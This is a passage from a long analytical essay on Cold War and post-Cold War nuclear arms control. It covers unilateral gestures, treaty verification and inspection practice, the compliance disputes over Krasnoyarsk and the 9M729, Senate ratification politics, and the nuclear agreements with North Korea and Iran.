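- The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan said that the Soviets had finished their tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up.
- Some officials suspected that the halt was aimed at Reagan's missile defence programme. A Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit suggests that they were partly right, since it explained how test limits could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.
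- Officials remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and suddenly resumed in 1961.
- Gorbachev went public a day after writing to Reagan, which Washington took as a sign that he wanted applause and did not expect agreement.

Washington replied with a step of its own, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. It hurried to publish the invitation before Gorbachev's announcement, but this step was no more successful, and TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

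The halt may have had some effect later. Bidgood and Revill think it revived discussion of test limits, which led to visits to each other's test sites in 1988 and the ratification in 1990 of two treaties from the 1970s. They also cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. But Collins (1999), in *Reply*, adds that the Reagan administration seemed intent on "pocketing" Soviet concessions and believed that its own toughness had produced them. Osgood did not allow for a rival who thinks pressure brought about the first step and therefore has a reason to apply more.

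### Bush and Gorbachev in autumn 1991

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but it made President George H. W. Bush and his advisers worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. They worried most about tactical weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, which were numerous and widely scattered and would have taken years to limit by treaty.

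On 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited it to take similar steps. He also ordered the strategic bombers off alert, and by the end of the next day none was on alert for the first time in over thirty years.

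Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also declared another year's halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin added further measures in January 1992.

The two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that about 2,100 of the weapons the United States destroyed were ground-launched. Within four years the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, mostly because of these initiatives. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) describes this as the largest numerical cut the United States has made in so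 short a time.

Bush prepared the other side for his offer better than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush then telephoned him before going on television. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine. The savings probably helped persuade them, since one official estimated the Soviet measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush also faced a large budget deficit, and his navy already wanted nuclear missiles off its surface ships.

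The pledges were quick to make because they included no data exchange or verification, two omissions that Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Neither side had told the other how many weapons it started with, and both had promised to store some weapons rather than destroy them, so nobody outside Russia could tell whether it had kept its promises. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept them, and Moscow answered that the pledges were goodwill and not obligations. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it told the president to seek talks on Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons.

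Washington was partly to blame for this. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the Americans were not ready to. The Soviet Union collapsed within weeks. But if Bush had insisted on verification in September, thousands of weapons would probably have stayed in the field during the collapse.

### When a step gets an answer

Bidgood and Revill also examine President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted plant. Moscow dropped its demand for a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Despite signing, the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

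Bidgood and Revill conclude that the other side is more likely to answer a one-sided step when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces, when the step gives up enough and is hard enough to reverse to look sincere, and when the leaders have talked privately first. Osgood, by contrast, advised using public announcements and the pressure of world opinion, an approach that made Reagan's officials suspicious. Bidgood and Revill also think that a fair amount of trust must already exist, which would mean that one-sided steps work worst between the enemies for whom Osgood designed them.

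The 1963 case suggests that trust is less essential, since it came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In both 1963 and 1991, each side had just finished a round of testing or building and could reply by giving up things it no longer needed much. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was in that position. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of this timing from that of better relations, but the pattern also fits Putin's unanswered offer of September 2025 to keep New START's limits, which came when the United States wanted to be free to respond to China's build-up. Bidgood and Revill doubt that one-sided nuclear steps will get many replies while the nuclear powers are modernising, and expect a better chance once funding and political support for those programmes level off.

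## Checking compliance and handling accusations of cheating

The missile treaties took far longer to negotiate than the pledges of 1991, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to check each other's compliance. As Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, these treaties had no neutral body to rule on compliance. Each government collected its own evidence and judged for itself whether the other was complying. If it had doubts, it could raise them in a joint commission or, as a last resort, leave the treaty.

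Negotiators wanted each government to be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Neither side expected to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, testifying for the INF Treaty in 1988, promised senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

### Satellites and lists

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and listening posts, which it can use to check compliance without entering another state's territory. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The agreements exempted existing construction practices, and this exemption later caused arguments.

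They also chose to limit things that satellites could count. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the former American commissioner Sidney Graybeal said that Washington had switched its focus from missiles to launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. Missiles in warehouses escaped the limit, but silos took a long time to build and were hard to hide. START I applied the same principle to bombers. The United States cut up old B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could photograph them.

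Satellites can't see inside a shed, so the next step was to exchange data. In SALT II the two governments agreed on a written count of each side's strategic weapons. For the INF Treaty they listed every missile, launcher and major piece of equipment, with its location and a diagram of each site. The Americans declared 2,332 items at 31 sites and the Soviets 5,439 at 130, according to the official history of the American inspection agency, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online. A list doesn't prove compliance, since a government can leave things off it. But once a government has signed the list, a single undeclared missile is evidence of a violation, so the other side can detect cheating without estimating the whole force.

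The lists had gaps. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect and no longer owned them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The State Department was not satisfied.

### Trying inspection out

The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War, and in 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits a year. The first real opening came in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main nuclear test sites in both countries. By July American scientists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan, within about 200 km of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

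When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its military made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions, but they could still measure how well the local rock carried tremors. This mattered because the rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less of a tremor than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger from a distance. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, and an analyst who applied Nevada's figures to Kazakhstan would tend to find violations that had not happened.

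The governments ran their own trial in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured measuring with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing shows the size of the explosion. This method brought foreign technicians very near a weapon, so the two sides had to agree in detail what their equipment could record. In June 1990 they signed new checking rules for the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty, and both came into force that December.

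Governments took a modest step between the two experiments. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the printed version of the agency's history, describes the Stockholm Document of September 1986, in which 35 states agreed to let four-person teams inspect large military exercises and gave up the right to refuse. The states carried out only five such inspections in 1987.

The effect of these trials is hard to judge. Gorbachev had already decided to accept more inspection, and the 1988 explosions came after he had signed the INF Treaty. But the seismic stations let Soviet officials host foreigners near a secret site, with little at stake, before a treaty required it.

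### An INF inspection

The Americans carried out their first INF inspection in July 1988 at an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. Washington gave 16 hours' notice of the team's arrival and sent the names of its members, according to FAS's *First American Inspections*. A team could have at most ten people. Soviet escorts met the inspectors at the Moscow airport and stayed with them throughout the visit.

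FAS describes what happened next. The team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, had to wait at least four hours before naming the base he wanted to see, and the Soviets then had nine hours to get him there. The base commander showed the inspectors a diagram and told them how many missiles and launchers to expect. They had 24 hours to search and needed about eight. Kelley then wrote a report in English and Russian, which he and the chief escort signed. The report covered only what the team had counted, and officials in Washington later decided whether the Soviet Union was complying.

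After the opening round of inspections, each side could make surprise visits to any declared site except former production plants. FAS's *INF Short-Notice Inspections* gives the quota as 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. By June 1994 each side had used all 105 visits allowed by then, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

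The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 American inspections and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors by the time inspections ended in May 2001. The inspection agency had already put the Soviet total at 554 in 1994, so the two offices must have counted differently. Either way, the Americans did more, mainly because the Soviets had about four times as many sites.

Several rules protected secrets unrelated to the treaty. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, stressed that his inspectors could not go wherever and whenever they liked. He explained in *The INF Treaty* that they could visit only listed sites and look only for listed systems. They searched only buildings and vehicles big enough to hold a banned item. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant* that Soviet inspectors at a General Dynamics plant in San Diego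 could open any container large enough for parts of a banned missile. With a size rule, escorts know in advance what they will have to show, so they can move secret papers and small components out of the way.

Because of these limits, inspectors were unlikely to find a missile hidden in a forest, so satellites and spies had to do that. But a hidden missile force also needs bases, trained crews and spare parts, and inspections made it risky to use the existing ones for this purpose.

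### The monitors at the gate

Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, because its factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm.

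The inspectors were not allowed into the factory, but they watched the gate day and night, patrolled the fence and measured every railcar large enough to carry a missile. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look inside. Soviet inspectors did similar work at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made motors for the Pershing II. They had less reason to be there, since the plant no longer made anything resembling a banned missile, but the Soviets wanted equal treatment.

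Opening eight canisters a year is a fair but incomplete deterrent. If the factory shipped 50 missiles a year and five were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would catch at least one about 60% of the time. If only one were disguised, the chance would be 16%. The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every missile, and the treaty allowed them to install a machine called CargoScan to do it.

CargoScan caused the most serious quarrel of the inspection years. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready. The Soviets objected to its safety rules and to how the Americans would store the tapes, and they wanted to be sure the scanner would show only the missile's dimensions. From 1 to 9 March a railcar carrying a missile sat in a building at the American compound while the two governments argued. Then the Soviets moved it and two others out without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested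 to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze.

According to FAS, experts from the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk working on the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. The Americans were scanning missiles by the end of March. It probably helped that the Soviets had let the inspectors open the disputed canister and see that it held three stages. It probably also helped that the Americans classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation, as the former inspector Justin Lifflander recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

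START I and New START applied these methods to long-range missiles, where the main difficulty was counting warheads without seeing their design. Inspectors chose a missile, the crew removed its nose cone and covered each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Under START I, the Americans complained that some Russian covers were too bulky to show how many warheads lay underneath. Some complaints were still open when the treaty expired in 2009. But *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (The Moscow Times, 2010) reports that Gottemoeller, who had recently finished negotiating New START, said in a July 2010 interview that none had amounted to an allegation of cheating.

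### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle questions about the SALT I agreements. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and technical advisers. They could discuss possible violations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so one government could ask about something odd without accusing the other of a violation. The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, though Graybeal said this gave neither a veto over his own government.

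One of the first American complaints concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans noticed that the radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in test flights. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment against such missiles, because otherwise a country could turn its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. But the Soviets might have been using the radar only to take measurements on the test range, which was legal. The Americans raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in the forbidden way, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

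The Soviets also complained that the large shelters the Americans put over Minuteman missile silos, to protect building work from the weather, hid the silos from satellites. Washington denied any concealment, but it cut the shelters to about half their size in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In both cases the accused government changed its behaviour while insisting that it had done nothing wrong. This is much easier in private, because the government doesn't have to explain to people at home why it gave way if it was innocent.

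The commission also dealt with a clear breach. By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 old missile launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, but they had not finished 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans could bring it up. They promised to finish by 1 June, and did. They also agreed to an American demand not to begin sea trials of any more submarines with replacement launchers until then, and kept to it.

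The commission did less well when the treaty was vague. SALT I barred the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced their own definition on the last day of the talks. When the Soviets deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, the commission had no agreed rule to apply, and the question passed to the SALT II negotiators. Graybeal told the senators that the United States could not rely on one-sided statements to influence the Soviets.

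### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission's best-known failure began in 1983, when the United States complained about a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 800 km inland and pointed across Siberia, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

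The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, which the ABM Treaty allowed. It was actually an early-warning radar, and they had apparently chosen the site for convenience. It would have been little use for missile defence. But the breach was clear, and publicising it suited Reagan's officials, who had just announced SDI, a missile defence programme that would itself violate the treaty if they built it. The Standing Consultative Commission had also lost influence. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that press reports of Soviet cheating left it less room to settle disputes.

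Reagan took his complaints about Soviet compliance to Gorbachev at Geneva and Reykjavik, and reported afterwards that nothing had changed (State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). Moscow made a counter-charge about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think it had some technical merit, but the Soviets never managed to trade one complaint for the other. In 1987 they let three members of Congress visit the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The visitors agreed that it was badly suited to missile defence, but doubted it would be much good at tracking satellites either. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited to tracking satellites.

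The Americans rejected a halt to construction and insisted that the Soviets take the radar down. They also indicated that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while it stood. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush agreeing to dismantle it, and by 1993 the Russians were planning to turn the site into a furniture factory. A presidential report that year, summarised by the physicist Hafemeister, called the radar a clear-cut violation without military significance.

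The United States decided not to object to a more important Russian breach. START I forbade a country to add warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and that it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have kept. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

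### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met 26 times during the 13 years of inspections, mostly to discuss practical matters such as the equipment at Votkinsk. The inspections ended in 2001, but the treaty's bans remained in force, and each side then had only its national technical means to check compliance.

In 2013 the Obama administration told Russia privately that it suspected a violation, and in 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above 500 km. Russia denied the accusation and asked for evidence. The United States said it had given enough detail for Moscow to identify the missile, but it did not name it, as the 9M729, until late 2017 and did not describe the violation publicly until November 2018.

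The United States said Russia had flown the 9M729 missile more than 500 km from a fixed launcher, then shorter distances from the mobile launcher it would use. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia's compliance therefore depended on whether the missile in the long flights was the same as the one on the mobile launcher. Russia apparently said it was not. The United States showed its evidence to some NATO allies and persuaded them, but did not show it to Russia. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 canister and launcher, but nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

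Russia countered that the United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile-defence tests, flew armed drones that counted as cruise missiles, and had put interceptors on land in the MK-41 launcher, which on ships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia had been making the first two complaints since about 2000, so it did not invent them for this dispute. Washington rejected all three. The complaint about the launcher had some substance, because the United States fired a cruise missile from an MK-41 on land in August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended. The Pentagon said the launchers in Europe were set up differently.

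The Special Verification Commission did not take up the 9M729 until late 2016, more than three years after the first private complaint. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

Sokov says the treaty collapsed partly because the two governments neglected the commission. They had created it for this purpose, but relied on occasional meetings and public statements instead. He does not claim that using the commission would have saved the treaty.

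The opposing argument is that Russia broke the treaty on purpose, and that no commission can settle a dispute with a government that wants the weapon. If the Americans described the pattern of tests correctly, it looks like an attempt to evade the rules without being caught. Russian leaders had also expressed doubts about the treaty before. Albertson says that in arms control with Putin's Russia generally, clever formats and verification schemes cannot remove an obstacle that lies in Moscow's own position. By 2018 Washington also had its own reasons to leave, because Trump's officials disliked the treaty, and China, which had never joined it, was building missiles with the banned ranges.

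The violation was probably deliberate, but Russian designers may have adapted a legal naval missile for use on land, and their government may have persuaded itself that the result was a different weapon. A technical commission would have been most useful in that case, because engineers could have compared the two missiles.

The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that a commission alone is unlikely to achieve much. The radar was on the agenda for six years, and Moscow gave it up when it wanted START more. In the 2014 dispute over the 9M729 missile, Washington had nothing comparable to offer. But the Krasnoyarsk talks had at least settled the facts, so Gorbachev had only a political decision to make in 1989. In the 9M729 dispute, the two governments never agreed on which missiles had been launched from where.

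The Americans also made backing down harder than it had been in the 1970s. Podvig and Woolf write that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to correct it. The administration also held back details that would have let the Russians answer the charge. In 1979, by contrast, Graybeal had said he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had kept the United States from explaining and defending a complaint. Calling a meeting of the commission in 2013 would probably not have saved the treaty, but it would have given Russia a private way to drop the missile before any army unit had it.

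## Home politics and agreements that a successor can undo

A government that has agreed with a hostile state on missiles and inspections still needs domestic approval. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. The next president can also withdraw from an agreement a predecessor signed, and a foreign government has to consider that when deciding how much to concede.

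### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups at another, and needs terms that both will accept. Putnam calls the agreements that a side could get approved at home its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

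Suppose country B will scrap 100 missiles, and the two sides are bargaining over how many country A will scrap in return. B's leadership will approve nothing below 60, and A's legislature will approve anything up to 140. If the negotiators split the difference, A scraps 100. Now suppose A's legislature will accept no more than 100. The midpoint falls to 80, so A keeps 20 more missiles even though its negotiator argued no better. But if the legislature's limit falls to 50, no number is acceptable to both countries and they can't reach a deal.

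Negotiators who knew the limit exactly would never sign something the legislature was going to reject. Usually they have to guess. Say both sides think A's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 140, and B makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand for *x* missiles. The legislature approves with probability (140 − *x*)/80, so B's expected gain above its minimum is

(*x* − 60)(140 − *x*)/80.

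B's expected gain is largest at *x* = 100, a demand that A's legislature will reject half the time. Asking for 80 would raise the chance of approval to 75% but cut the expected gain from 20 missiles to 15. So a legislature can reject a treaty even when both governments have bargained sensibly. If rejection would itself hurt B, for example by setting off an arms race, B should ask for less.

Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when leaders mean to keep a promise but cannot get approval for it. Other governments can find this hard to distinguish from bad faith, since a leader who has changed course may blame the legislature. American negotiators have long used the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties to their advantage. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam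 thinks the rule gets the United States better terms but also makes other governments warier of dealing with it.

Leaders may need consent at home from groups that do not vote on an agreement, such as the military. Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev could not drop his demand on missile defence without losing the support of his generals.

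### What senators charge

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Senators had spent five months on it, and they held up the final debate for several days while Secretary of State Shultz went back to Geneva to settle questions that two committees had raised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The main concession they won was a limit on the president's power. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow tests of parts of his missile defence system, and Democrats wanted to prevent a repeat. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, proposed a condition that held the White House to the meaning its own officials had given the treaty in the hearings, unless the Senate approved a change. It passed by 72 to 27, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. In a message on 10 June, Reagan (1988) played the dispute down and said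 he did not expect it to affect how the treaty worked.

Democratic presidents have had to make larger concessions to get arms control treaties ratified. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, attribute this to the fact that most senators know less than the president about whether the enemy will comply. A hawk, meaning someone with a reputation for favouring a hard line, would not sign a bad deal, so a hawk's signature reassures them. A dove might want to cut weapons even if the enemy cheated, so senators learn little from a dove's signature. They look instead to a colleague who knows the subject and is more hawkish than they are. That senator can demand concessions in return for an endorsement, usually weapons that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still credible after the president has made these concessions, because a hawkish senator would demand far more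 to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

The Senate voted very differently on two similar treaties. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which President George W. Bush signed with Putin, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and had no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, yet the Senate approved it unanimously. Obama's New START set a somewhat lower limit and added inspections, but the Senate approved it by only 71 to 26.

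Obama negotiated mainly with Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Senate Republican, whom his colleagues had more or less deputised to bargain for them. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. In November, after Republican gains in the midterm elections, he raised the figure to about $85 billion. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* describes the May promise as an increase of $10 billion. Both figures probably refer to the same plan, with most of the $80 billion already expected. If so, only about $14 billion of the $85 billion was extra money.

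Kyl accepted the concessions but voted against the treaty. On 16 November he announced that he did not think the Senate could finish with it that year, so Obama had to find other Republican votes. Obama left the spending promises in place and won over Bob Corker of Tennessee, among others. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, including Johnny Isakson, who thanked the committee's leaders for amendments that protected missile defence and modernisation, "the two contentious points", according to the Congressional Record (2010).

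The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) approved the treaty on condition that, before it took effect, the president certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the strategic force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) and to speed up the design of two new plants for plutonium and uranium work. If Congress provided less money than the ten-year plan called for, he had to report within 60 days on how he would make up the gap and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. These conditions were weaker than they appear, because a president can certify an intention and later change it. In early 2012 the administration postponed the plutonium plant for at least five years.

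Kreps and colleagues conclude that a treaty negotiated by a dovish leader may reduce a country's total military effort by less than the cuts in it suggest. Hawkish leaders also make concessions to win support at home, but they mind them less. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs asked Nixon for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber in return for supporting SALT I, and Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to build them anyway. Cameron recounts that Defense Secretary McNamara had earlier told the Senate that the 1963 test ban could widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

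But the evidence for the theory is thin. Kreps and colleagues compare only two pairs of treaties, and much besides the president changed between 2002 and 2010. Russia had invaded Georgia, and Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart. Kreps and colleagues also accept that outsiders can rarely tell a senator who fears the treaty from one who wants the president to fail, and the two behave identically in their model. President Carter's bargaining with Senator Sam Nunn over the defence budget fits the theory better, since it was bringing SALT II close to approval before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

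### Do hawks have an easier time?

The saying goes that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism. Researchers have tested this idea with survey experiments in which people read about an invented leader's peace initiative and only the leader's reputation varies. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found that hawks have an advantage at home. Voters had more confidence in a peace effort when a hawk led it, and tended to conclude that the hawk was really a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

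Peace also depends on the enemy's response, and doves may be better than hawks at winning cooperation from the other side. In April and May 2021, researchers asked two samples of American adults (2,389 and 2,186 people) to imagine a Russian president in 2027 who closes military bases in the Arctic. They described him to some people as a hawk and to others as a dove, then asked whether the United States should close bases in return.

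When the United States was the stronger side in the Arctic and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk. Support was 16 percentage points higher if the leader was a dove, and respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When Russia was the stronger side and closed one of its nine bases, only about 17% wanted to reciprocate with a hawk. Support was less than three points higher for a dove, which is too small to count as a real difference. Respondents still thought the dove more sincere, but they did not want to fall further behind. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases instead of one, overall support for reciprocating rose from 18% to 44%, and it was six points higher for a dove than for a hawk.

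These results suggest that the best pairing might be a hawk in the country where peace is harder to sell and a dove in the other, roughly as with Reagan and Gorbachev. But the respondents had no party leaders telling them what to think of the deal, and they were not the senators who would vote on it. The experiments are better evidence of the pressure a leader faces than of what the leader will do.

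### Going round the Senate

A president who cannot find 67 Senate votes can make an agreement that is not a treaty. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to do this more often as the parties grow further apart. Bill Clinton did this with North Korea and Barack Obama with Iran, and a Republican successor abandoned each agreement. A treaty would have been harder to abandon, but perhaps not by much, since George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate.

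Under both agreements, each side also took a step, checked that the other had done its part, and then took the next step. This ought to limit what either can lose if the other cheats.

### North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and American officials considered bombing the site. Former president Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart talks. On 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

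North Korea promised to freeze the reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from its fuel, to stop building two larger reactors, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations. The agreement left the hardest steps until last, since North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium work only once a large part of the new reactor project was complete, and had to finish dismantling its old plants only once both new reactors were complete.

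North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years. The oil arrived, though often late. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress, and many of them resented paying for the deal. Washington was slow to lift sanctions, and the international consortium building the new reactors poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Some of the delay was involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, because Clinton wanted to deliver more than Congress would fund.

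North Korea was also cheating. It had obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. In the Agreed Framework it had promised to carry out an earlier accord with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The American envoy James Kelly raised the enrichment work in Pyongyang in October 2002. According to the Americans, his hosts admitted to it, though North Korea later denied having made the admission. The consortium stopped the oil in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It exploded its first bomb in October 2006.

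North Korea's enrichment programme was a real violation, but several Bush administration officials had already wanted to end the Agreed Framework. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. Washington could have confronted North Korea over enrichment while continuing to pay for the plutonium freeze. The enrichment programme was probably years from producing a weapon, whereas the fuel stored at Yongbyon could yield plutonium within months, and did once the freeze ended.

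Six-country talks produced a new agreement in 2005 based on the principle of "action for action". North Korea shut the reactor down in 2007 and blew up its cooling tower in 2008, but the talks broke down that December over how inspectors would check what it had declared.

The summits between Trump and Kim Jong Un reversed the order, starting with the leaders. Before they met in Singapore in June 2018, Kim had stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Their joint statement included a promise to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" but no schedule, definitions or inspections. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in exchange for the lifting of the UN's most damaging sanctions. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon and left without a deal.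 Officials met once more, in Stockholm that October, without reaching an agreement. Kim declared soon afterwards that he no longer felt bound by his halt to testing, and in March 2022 North Korea launched an intercontinental missile again. By 2025 outside estimates put its arsenal at about 50 warheads.

### Iran

In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, secretly met Iranian diplomats in Muscat, the capital of Oman, whose sultan had offered to mediate. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were already negotiating with Iran in public and making no progress. At a second secret meeting, in March 2013, Deputy Secretary of State William Burns indicated that Washington might accept a limited enrichment programme in Iran under strict monitoring. Iran cared about this concession most, and Obama could hardly have tried it out in public. The two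 sides used the secret channel much more after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June. Vaynman thinks this kind of change of leader can open the way to an agreement. Most of America's partners learned of the meetings only that autumn, when much of the text of an agreement already existed, and the French in particular were annoyed.

The interim deal of 24 November 2013 tested both sides, and each would have lost little if the other had stopped complying. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, began to dilute or convert its stock of 20% enriched uranium, and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return it received about $7 billion in sanctions relief over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money, released in instalments.

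The full agreement followed on 14 July 2015. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, to 300 kg. By American estimates, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The main limits were to last 10 to 15 years. Iran had to act first, and the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that it had done so.

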